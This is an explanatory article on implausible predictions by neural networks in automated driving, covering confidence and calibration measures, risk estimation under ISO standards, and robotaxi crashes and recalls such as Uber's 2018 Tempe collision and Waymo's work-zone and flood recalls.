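# Implausible predictions by neural networks in unusual driving scenes: how the risk is measured and reduced

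## What an implausible prediction is and how its risk is measured

Automated vehicles depend on neural networks to turn camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the road. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters, often many millions of them, which developers fit to examples instead of writing rules by hand. Modern networks are usually accurate on scenes that resemble those examples, but on other scenes they sometimes make implausible predictions. An implausible prediction is an output that conflicts with physical law or settled knowledge of the road, such as a car that floats above the ground, an obstacle labelled "road", or a forecast path that runs through a building. It counts as implausible whatever confidence the network gives it.

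Implausible predictions come mostly from unusual inputs, which are scenes or objects that are absent from the training data or very rare in it. Research papers call these out-of-distribution inputs or corner cases. What counts as unusual changes over time. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the electric scooter. Nobody foresaw it when researchers compiled many of the standard datasets, so a detector trained on them would generally classify its rider as a pedestrian.

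### Three tasks and the confidence behind them

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, such as "road" for the asphalt ahead and "pavement" for the kerb beside it. Object detection finds objects and draws a labelled box around each, in the image or in three dimensions, for example around a parked van 30 metres ahead. Path prediction, which the papers call trajectory prediction, forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds, for example that a cyclist will swing left to pass the van. In many vehicles the path predictor takes detected objects as input, so an impossible box can lead to an impossible path.

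For each pixel or box the network computes a raw score *z* for every class it knows. A function called the softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)*

Suppose a network gives a pixel a score of 4 for road, 1 for pavement and 0 for car. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% of their total. Confidence is the probability a network assigns to its own output, usually the largest of these shares, so here the network labels the pixel "road" with 93.6% confidence.

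The softmax shares for each pixel always add up to 100%, so if a pixel belongs to a mattress and the network has no class for mattresses, the softmax still divides the full 100% among classes such as road, pavement and car. Abrecht and colleagues trace the problem to a "closed world" assumption, which is that everything belongs to a fixed set of classes, although real roads contain objects outside that set. They conclude that softmax values are not probabilities of being correct.

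### What counts as implausible

The field's vocabulary comes largely from *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, a 2020 paper by Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger of Volkswagen and the car supplier Valeo. The paper sorts the weaknesses of deep networks into five categories: lack of generalization, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. Lack of plausibility is the category that concerns the output. It covers predictions of pedestrians in physically impossible positions and of objects with impossible shapes or sizes. It also covers misplaced confidence, since networks tend to be overconfident and give some false predictions a high confidence.

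These two defects, impossible outputs and misplaced confidence, share one name. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, keep the five categories but join the two defects, describing the problem as high confidence in outputs that violate physical laws or common sense. Schwalbe (2023), in slides on safety methods from the supplier Continental, lists "insufficient plausibility" and "unreliable confidence information" as separate concerns. Separating them seems better because a developer finds impossible outputs by comparing them with knowledge about the world, but needs a record of how often the network was right to find misplaced confidence.

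Keser (2023), in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, defines plausibility as the degree to which outputs agree with established domain knowledge or expected behaviour. An output can therefore be more or less plausible, and "expected behaviour" is a much looser standard than physical law. For example, cars usually stand on the ground, but there are real exceptions.

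The table below illustrates this with two simple tests, using invented examples and numbers. One is a plausibility check, a test separate from the network, which here rejects any road user more than half a metre above the road surface. The other rejects any output with a confidence below 80%.

| Kind of output | Example | Height check | Confidence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible | A bus with the label "truck", at 60% | accepts | rejects |
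| Implausible | A pedestrian three metres up in the air, at 70% | rejects | rejects |
| Confidently wrong | An unfamiliar stop sign with the label "speed limit", at 97% | accepts | accepts |
| Correct but surprising | A real car on the upper deck of a transporter, at 85% | rejects | accepts |

The misread stop sign passes both tests. The real car on the transporter fails the height check even though the network is right about it, and a vehicle that discards the detection fails to account for part of the transporter. A prediction can also be both implausible and confidently wrong, as a floating pedestrian predicted with 99% confidence would be.

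Keser points out that a check which runs only when the network produces an output can catch false detections but never missed objects, because a missed object gives it nothing to examine. This limitation matters most in object detection, where a missed car has no box. In segmentation, every pixel gets a label, so a missed obstacle is at least marked as something else, such as "road", and a check could examine that label.

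Too little confidence can also be dangerous. In *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020) compared a network's decision about an image with the decision a person would make. They studied small disturbances of ordinary images, not rare scenes, but one of their cases, in which the network is unsure about something that any person can see clearly, also applies to rare scenes. In a car that shares control with its driver, the system may then try to hand back control when the driver trusts it to cope and has stopped paying attention.

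### From a weak network to a dangerous vehicle

An implausible output can do harm only through the vehicle's behaviour. Abrecht and colleagues describe how this happens using the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without any technical fault. In this model, a network has a functional insufficiency, a lasting weakness that may come from its data, its design or the way its developers tested it. A triggering condition, which is something in the scene, activates the weakness. The network then produces a bad output, called an output insufficiency, which may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

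Their example is a road sign that requires drivers to stop but looks like nothing in the training data. The gap in the data is the source of the weakness, and the sign is the trigger. The network misreads the sign, and the vehicle drives on. Unfamiliar inputs only make mistakes more likely, so a network can also read such a sign correctly. If it mistakes the sign for another one that requires drivers to stop, the output is wrong but the vehicle still stops. Sämann and colleagues similarly distinguish an *error*, a measurable malfunction of the network, from a *failure*, a malfunction of the whole vehicle such as unnecessary braking.

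Whether an error turns into a failure can depend on nearby traffic. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) considers a vehicle that swerves to avoid plates of ice. Swerving is not hazardous in itself, but it may endanger a car in the next lane or destabilise the vehicle enough to endanger its own passengers. A swerve around an obstacle that does not exist carries the same dangers without any safety benefit.

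Abrecht and colleagues conclude from the chain that addressing bad outputs directly will not be enough, and that developers have to start from the underlying weaknesses. Their reason is that the same bad output can have different causes. For example, a network may miss a stop sign because an attacker has placed a disruptive pattern in the scene or because the sign's design is new, and training against such patterns does not help the network recognize the new design. The argument is convincing for a missed stop sign, since an absent detection breaks no physical law and no rule about the output will reveal it. It is less convincing for a floating car, since a rule that cars rest on the ground applies whether fog, a strange vehicle or an attacker produced the floating box. Plausibility checks are appealing mainly because they work in this way regardless of the cause.

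### The general measures

Four measures recur in the experiments on this subject. The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic.

Calibration is how closely a network's stated confidence matches the share of its outputs that are correct, and calibration error measures the difference. A tester groups the outputs by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a detector might return 100 boxes that fall into two groups. The first has 60 boxes with a mean confidence of 95%, but only 51 (85%) are correct, a gap of ten percentage points. The second has 40 boxes with a mean confidence of 70%, and 28 (70%) are correct, so there is no gap. The calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or six percentage points.

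Rare cases barely affect such an average. If 20 outputs in 10,000 concern unusual objects, and all 20 are wrong at 99% confidence, they add at most 0.2 points to the calibration error. Abrecht and colleagues note that networks are typically poorly calibrated, and that calibration gets worse on data from outside the training distribution. A low calibration error in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence about a scene with an overturned lorry. Sämann and colleagues mention a correction called temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one fitted number before the softmax. Dividing the scores of the earlier pixel by 2 lowers its confidence from 93.6% to 73.6% but does not change the label "road". Because temperature scaling uses the same number for a familiar street and for the mattress, it cannot distinguish them on its own.

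FPR95 measures the false alarms produced by an anomaly score, a number meant to be high where the input is unlike the training data. The tester lowers the alarm threshold until it catches 95% of the unusual pixels or images, then calculates the share of normal ones that also set off the alarm. A lower share is better. With 20 unusual images and 1,000 normal ones, for example, the tester lowers the threshold until it catches 19 of the unusual images. If 120 normal images also exceed that threshold, the FPR95 is 12%.

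Unusual scenes are rare on the road, so a threshold that wrongly flags 12% of ordinary images produces mostly false alarms. If one image in 10,000 is unusual, this threshold gives roughly 1,200 false alarms for each true one.

Average precision takes account of this imbalance. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified. The tester ranks all images by their anomaly score, notes the precision at each place where an unusual image appears, and takes the mean. Suppose the unusual images among five rank first and third. The precision is 1/1 at the first place and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision is 0.83. A random ranking of a large set would score about the share of unusual images in it, so values from test sets with different mixtures are hard to compare. In object detection, the same term refers to a measure of the detector itself. The tester ranks the detector's boxes by confidence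 and counts a box as correct if it overlaps a real object of the right class closely enough.

A risk-coverage curve shows how a system's error rate changes as it refuses its less confident outputs. Coverage is the share of outputs the system accepts, and risk here means the error rate among them. If a system accepts 100 detections and ten are wrong, the error rate is 10%. If it accepts only the 80 most confident and four of those are wrong, the rate falls to 5%, and with one error among the 50 most confident it falls to 2%. But if confident errors are common, so that five of the 50 most confident detections are wrong, the rate at that point is still 10% and filtering by confidence has not helped. The curve doesn't show what the vehicle does about the outputs it refuses. It may slow down or consult another sensor, but refusing half of its detections would make it impractical to drive.

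None of these measures specifically counts implausible outputs or reflects how serious an error is. Counting implausible outputs requires writing a rule and counting its violations. In path prediction, for example, the off-road rate is the share of predicted paths or points that lie outside the drivable area. Abrecht and colleagues object to averages because standard scores weight all errors and objects equally, even though labeling a person as road is worse than labeling a bus as a truck, and nearby objects usually matter more to the vehicle than distant ones.

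### Risk as a product

In safety engineering, risk usually means exposure multiplied by severity. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* refines this by following an accident backwards, from the severity of the harm through the chances of controlling the situation to exposure to the hazard and the triggering conditions behind it. For implausible predictions the product might have four factors:

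*harm rate = f × p × u × h*

Here *f* is how often the vehicle encounters an unusual input, and *p* is the chance that the output is then implausible. *u* is the chance that an implausible output goes unnoticed, and *h* is the chance that an unnoticed one causes harm.

Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres and meets one unusual input every 1,000 kilometres, or 1,000 in total. The network's output is implausible for 5% of them, or 50. The vehicle's checks miss 20% of those 50, or ten, and one in a hundred of the missed outputs leads to harm. That gives 0.1 harmful events per million kilometres, or one every ten million kilometres.

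Halving either *p*, through better training, or *u*, through a better plausibility check, lowers the rate to one event in twenty million kilometres if the other factors stay the same. But the factors depend on one another. If new training data removes the easy mistakes, the remaining implausible outputs may be the ones that the checks were already missing, and then *u* rises as *p* falls. Developers therefore have to measure each factor on the cases that passed the previous step, and they cannot use a check's miss rate in ordinary traffic as its miss rate on unusual inputs.

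The product also leaves out the effects of false alarms. A strict check lowers *u*, but it may create a new danger each time it rejects a real car on a transporter. That danger should be calculated separately.

The largest difficulty is that the factors are small and the cases are scarce. A tester who tries 300 independent unusual scenes and sees no implausible output has at best barely shown that *p* is below 1%, because with a true rate of 1%, all 300 results would still be clean about one time in twenty. The tested scenes are also ones that somebody thought of or happened to record, while *f* includes everything else on the road. Abrecht and colleagues add that a rare event of high severity can matter as much for safety as a frequent one of low severity, so developers cannot ignore the rare cases.

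### How the standards treat the problem

ISO 26262, the oldest of the main standards, covers hazards from systematic and random faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as built but are inadequate for their task, and from foreseeable misuse. It requires manufacturers to analyse possible triggering conditions, set acceptance criteria for the residual risk, validate the risk from unknown scenarios and monitor vehicles in operation (ISO, 2022). ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on machine learning, including redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its images.

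By this division, an implausible prediction from an intact network belongs under ISO 21448. Pavlitska and colleagues made the most direct attempt to rate its risk, but they used the hazard analysis from ISO 26262. They combined it with the threat analysis that ISO/SAE 21434 prescribes for cybersecurity, and applied both to each of the five limitations that Sämann and colleagues had named. They considered camera-based perception in vehicles of SAE Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions but may need the driver to take over, while a Level 4 car needs no driver as a fallback.

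The hazard analysis assigns a class for severity (how bad the injuries would be), exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (how well the driver or others could still avert the harm). Together, the classes determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Pavlitska and colleagues describe the hazard from lack of plausibility as an implausible output, such as a false obstacle, that triggers an incorrect manoeuvre. They rate its controllability C2 because the driver can possibly regain control. They rate controllability C3, the worst class, for lack of efficiency, explainability and robustness, for reasons such as the driver being unable to intervene in time or not knowing that anything is wrong.

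They conclude that lack of plausibility has a "relatively low safety impact" but a higher security risk, because an attacker could mislead the vehicle without triggering its usual safety responses by placing an object in the scene that looks believable but makes no sense there. They rate this threat as medium and note that monitoring can detect such an attack. For safety, they recommend checking whether the outputs of perception are plausible.

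They do not argue separately for the low safety rating and seem to base it mainly on the C2 class. If so, the rating has weak support at Level 4, because the same analysis assigns C3 to robustness on the grounds that there is no driver fallback at Level 4 and above. That reason applies equally to a false obstacle in front of a robotaxi. At the highest classes of severity and exposure, changing C3 to C2 lowers the ASIL from D to C. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on this kind of hazard analysis, identifies controllability as a frequent source of misjudgement and notes that a single error there can change the ASIL.

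The rating also depends on how the analysis categorizes mistakes. Its plausibility entry concerns false obstacles, which the network detects where there are none. Labeling a real obstacle as empty road conflicts with settled knowledge just as badly, but the analysis covers missed objects under generalization and robustness, both of which its conclusion names as key limitations. The low rating therefore applies to false obstacles, not to implausible predictions as a whole.

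Even a correct low rating does not show that a component is safe. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that a component rated QM, the class below ASIL A for which ordinary quality management suffices, can still contribute to a hazard covered by ISO 21448. Warg, Skoglund and colleagues go further in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* and argue that the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 is not directly suitable for automated driving. They propose setting a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as minor collisions or deaths, and requiring the vehicle to stay within it. A product of factors like the one above could be compared with these limits, if the factors can be estimated.

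Pavlitska and colleagues state that the risk levels are their own judgement, made without incident data or validation by several experts, and that their purpose was to find the weaknesses that most deserve closer study. A test of their rating against real incidents would best start with vehicles that have nobody at the wheel, because a controllability of C2 is hardest to defend for them.

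## Robotaxi crashes and recalls in rare scenes

Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and two US agencies keep public records of their failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, collects recall filings written by manufacturers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates a few road accidents in much greater depth.

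Robotaxi operators usually own their cars and repair defects with a wireless software update, sometimes months before they file a recall. US law requires the filing even when the defect has already been fixed, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. The size of a recall is a poor measure of how often something went wrong, because every car that runs the affected software counts as defective. A single event involving one car can therefore lead to the recall of a whole fleet.

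Separating automated driving into three stages helps locate a failure. Perception finds and classifies the things around the vehicle, path prediction forecasts their movements, and planning chooses the vehicle's own speed and path. Implausible outputs can arise in perception or path prediction, but poor planning can also make a vehicle behave dangerously even when both are correct.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose class kept changing

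On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the vehicle's own data to reconstruct the last seconds in far more detail than the recall filings give. The vehicle was a Volvo to which Uber had added cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. It was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in the right-hand lane. The operator at the wheel was supposed to intervene in emergencies. The woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

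Uber's software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It assigned most classes a typical goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. It then forecast the object's path from that goal and the object's tracking history, which is the series of positions where the sensors had already detected it. If the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, as if the object had just appeared. An object reclassified as "other" also had no goal, so the software forecast that it would stay where it was.

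The NTSB's timeline contains these classes and forecasts for the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
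| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. Even when a class lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assumed the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle and forecast that she would travel along the lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it might have forecast a crossing from her measured speed if it had steadily classified her as a pedestrian.

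Much of this output was implausible whatever the scene, because cars do not turn into bicycles and an object that keeps appearing in new places is not stationary. Some lines of the table look ordinary on their own, since bicycles often travel along traffic lanes, so a check that examined one output at a time would have accepted them. A check for consistency over time could have raised an alarm about four seconds before the impact, when the class had already changed twice. The usefulness of that alarm would depend on how often the software also changed the class of harmless objects, which a timeline of one crash cannot show.

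A correct forecast would have helped even 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software forecast a bicycle continuing along the next lane. The Volvo was then about 48 metres away. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, a car at this speed needs about 42 metres to stop within those limits. That left little margin for delays in the computer and the brakes, but the car didn't have to stop completely, because slowing down would also have given the woman more time to clear the lane.

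The software's planning then made matters worse. It did not forecast a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding one would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. In such emergencies, the software suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had introduced this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres around hazards that did not exist. After the second had passed, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

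Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented this, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The result supports having a second system that does not depend on the first one's classifications, although Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors.

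The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, not the software's forecasts. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from software that could not classify this pedestrian or predict her path. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow, even when braking can only soften an impact.

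The crash is also relevant to the controllability class C2, which Pavlitska and colleagues gave to implausible outputs because a driver may be able to regain control. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. This operator looked away for about five of the last six seconds and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision. A human driver is therefore weak protection if long periods of uneventful driving have led them to stop watching.

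### Phoenix, 2023: a pickup towed at an odd angle

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. The pickup was behind a tow truck. The Drive's *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes* (2024) describes it as facing backwards and askew across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. Neither robotaxi had a passenger, and the collisions caused only minor damage.

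Waymo (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. The direction a vehicle faces is normally a good clue to where it will go next. That clue is misleading when a pickup is towed backwards, and less familiar still when the pickup is also at an angle. The failure was therefore in path prediction, and nothing in Waymo's explanation suggests that the cars failed to see the pickup.

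The forecast was probably implausible, but public accounts describe it only in words. If it showed the pickup driving away from the tow truck, it conflicted with the physical connection between them, and a plausibility check that had information about the connection could have caught the error. A forecast that only misjudged how far the pickup would swing out would have been wrong but possible, and a plausibility check probably could not have caught it.

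Waymo began to install a fix on 20 December, nine days after the collisions. In February 2024 it recalled 444 vehicles, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025). The second collision is important despite the small damage, because it indicates a systematic error. Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas two human drivers would judge the same odd load more or less separately. For the same reason, a company learns much less from sending ten identical cars past one strange truck than from testing ten different strange trucks.

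Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox reported a related problem in 2025. According to the defect description reproduced in CarComplaintData's *Recall 25E029000* (2025), Zoox's software could inaccurately predict the movement of a vehicle that slowly approaches from the side and then stops, and might then be unable to avoid a crash. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) shows that Zoox reported an incident on 13 April and updated all affected cars by 17 April. The prediction was wrong, but there is less reason to call it implausible, because slow cars at the side of the road sometimes stop and sometimes pull out, and either forecast agrees with physics and ordinary road knowledge.

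### Gates and chains: objects the cars missed

In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NBC Washington reports that the software sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects. KTVU reports 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, while NBC Washington reports at least seven. None of the collisions in the recall caused an injury. NHTSA had opened its investigation in May 2024 after 22 incident reports. Its officials said several of the incidents under investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

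If the reported explanation is right, these were perception failures, and a check on detected objects cannot catch a missed chain or any other missed object. The public descriptions do not show whether Waymo's software also labelled the space where the chain hung as free road, which would have been an implausible prediction.

### Correct perception and a poor decision

The clearest case of a planning failure occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio and injured no one. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down for such water on faster roads but not stop.

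By this account the car recognized the hazard, so the flood is not evidence of an implausible output. However, "potentially untraversable" does not specify the depth the software estimated, and if it mistook a metre of water for a few centimetres, perception was partly to blame. But the defect Waymo reported was in how the car responded, and a car that stops for any water it cannot confidently judge would have been safe even with a poor estimate.

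Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from floods by restricting service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, and by changing the cars' maps. This lowers *f*, the frequency of the unusual input in the product of risk factors, but doesn't change how the car behaves once it reaches the water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA (2026) told the company to describe it. The restrictions may not have been enough. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

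A crash on 8 May 2026 resembles the one in Tempe. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarizes the company's filing. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the same recall, adds that the software had recognized the signal correctly but did not reliably follow it while the officer was out of sight.

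Waymo's software stopped acting on an earlier instruction here, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. But Waymo's car had interpreted the scene correctly. Its sensors could not detect an officer at that moment, so a plausibility check would not have rejected the output "No officer visible". The car needed a rule that an order to stop remains in force until somebody withdraws it. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

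School buses probably belong with these cases. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for such a bus but drove on too early. Their initial braking suggests that the software had recognized the bus, but it could have misread the lights a few seconds later. The evidence for a pure planning failure is therefore weaker than in the flood case.

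Waymo's repair may not have worked. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations, at least five of them after the November 2025 software update meant to fix the problem. A year later, NHTSA opened a review of nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

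### Work zones and smoke: failures at an unknown stage

Waymo's recall over freeway work zones involves many more events than the flood recall, but it is much harder to identify the stage at which the failure occurred. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

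Waymo writes that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the closure signs, which points to a perception failure. For the Bay Area, it says that the software put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognize the work zone. A car that recognizes the cones but drives between them to avoid a merging lorry has made a poor decision, whereas interpreting the closed lane as open is an implausible prediction, because a row of cones across a lane is a well-known sign that the lane is closed.

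A passenger's account from May fits either explanation. He told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that cars were merging all around and that his Waymo sped up despite construction signs and lights. The software may have been avoiding the merging traffic, or it may have failed to recognize the work zone. Waymo has since improved the recognition of work zones, raised their priority over other freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. These changes address both possibilities, so they don't show which one occurred.

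The slowdown is the most interesting of these changes because even an uncertain output from the network is enough to make the car more cautious. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

The problem returned in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

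On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes. AutoSpies puts it at 4,488 vehicles. The recall covers eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Tiền Phong reports that in the first eight, the cars did not correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. This again suggests a perception failure, though the account is secondary. On 6 November Waymo had restricted where and when its cars could operate. The last three incidents happened after that, so such restrictions can also fail.

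Zoox's July 2026 recall over heavy smoke is similarly ambiguous. It covers the company's 105 vehicles and followed an event on 20 June, when an unoccupied car drove into the scene of an active fire. According to Zoox's description, quoted in Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, no cones closed off the lane, and after entering, the car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped.

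In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox states that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This has at least three possible explanations. The networks may have produced no output for the smoke. They may have produced a false output, such as mistaking dense smoke for a solid object at the last moment, which would explain the hard braking. Or they may have detected the smoke correctly, but the planning software had no suitable response. Only mistaking smoke for an object would clearly be an implausible prediction.

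Fires and police operations are rare for any single car but not for a fleet. A week before the Zoox recall, the head of US vehicle safety warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Developers can therefore expect such scenes and collect examples, even if they cannot foresee the details of each one.

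In several other cases, the public information covers only how the cars behaved. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox reports that its cars crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections, which could result from a misread line, a wrong forecast or a bad plan. BGR mentions that 58 incident reports prompted a federal investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology. Tesla sells this technology to private owners as a driver-assistance system, so drivers may correct many errors before they lead to a reported incident. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that NHTSA also opened an investigation of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, one day after the vehicle launched in Austin. Neither the number of reports nor an open investigation is evidence of an implausible output.

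In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. If the NTSB publishes a timeline like the one for the Tempe crash, outsiders will be able to see what the software detected and forecast before the collision.

### What incident reports leave out

Recall filings identify a defect and its remedy, but they are poor material for research on neural networks. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its filings on floods and on freeway work zones. None of the accounts above includes confidence values. Even the NTSB's timeline gives only one class at a time, so readers cannot tell whether Uber's software classified the woman as a vehicle with 95% or 40% confidence. A simple threshold might have made the car slow down if the confidence was low, but high confidence would have called for better training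 or a separate check.

The reports also omit the number of similar scenes the cars encountered, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The 13 intrusions by Waymo's fleet in the spring of 2026 would be a failure rate of 1.3% if the fleet met 1,000 freeway closures, but 0.013% if it met 100,000. The NTSB does report that Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but that count does not show how often somebody crossed in the dark between intersections.

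Without a denominator, it is also hard to judge whether a repair worked. The 13 events in the summer recall fell within 38 days, and the 11 in the November recall within 40. These similar counts don't show whether the June update reduced the risk per closure, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, the fleet and its routes changed, and the company's summer filing refers to "other events" that it does not count. The update may have greatly reduced the risk, but the later events show that it did not eliminate it.

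The companies do not describe their training data in the recall accounts, so it is uncertain whether these scenes were unusual relative to that data. Work zones are common on American freeways. A network may have been trained on thousands of them and still fail on one arrangement of cones, or it may have been trained on very few at freeway speed.

### Fleet crash rates

Crash rates published per distance driven make Waymo's cars look much safer than human drivers. Potter reports the most recent figures, which show 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries over the distance the cars drove without a human driver. Earlier figures were similar. BGR, writing after the school-bus recall, gives reductions of 91% and 80%, and Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse in June 2026.

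All these percentages come from Waymo. An independent Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. The falling rate shows improvement over Waymo's own past, but it cannot confirm the comparison with human drivers.

Even if the company's figures are exactly right, readers can learn little from them about rare scenes. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions, so they are not counted in a crash rate, although workers may have been standing in those lanes. Rare scenes also have little effect on an average. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance and the robotaxis have 18, a reduction of 82%. If two of the 18 happen in rare scenes and that number doubles, the reduction falls only to 80%. If human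 drivers would have averaged half a crash in those same scenes, the robotaxis were already four times as dangerous there before the doubling. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous in rare scenes such as closed lanes, so Waymo's safety record and California's ban do not contradict each other.

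## Why networks can be confident far from their training data

Public reports on robotaxi failures do not show how confident the cars' networks were in their mistakes, but theory gives a partial answer for networks in general. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common type of network becomes almost certain of one class if its input is multiplied by a large enough number. Later experiments found that networks often become less confident on unusual images. These findings do not conflict, because the proof is about scaled-up inputs and the experiments tested unusual images.

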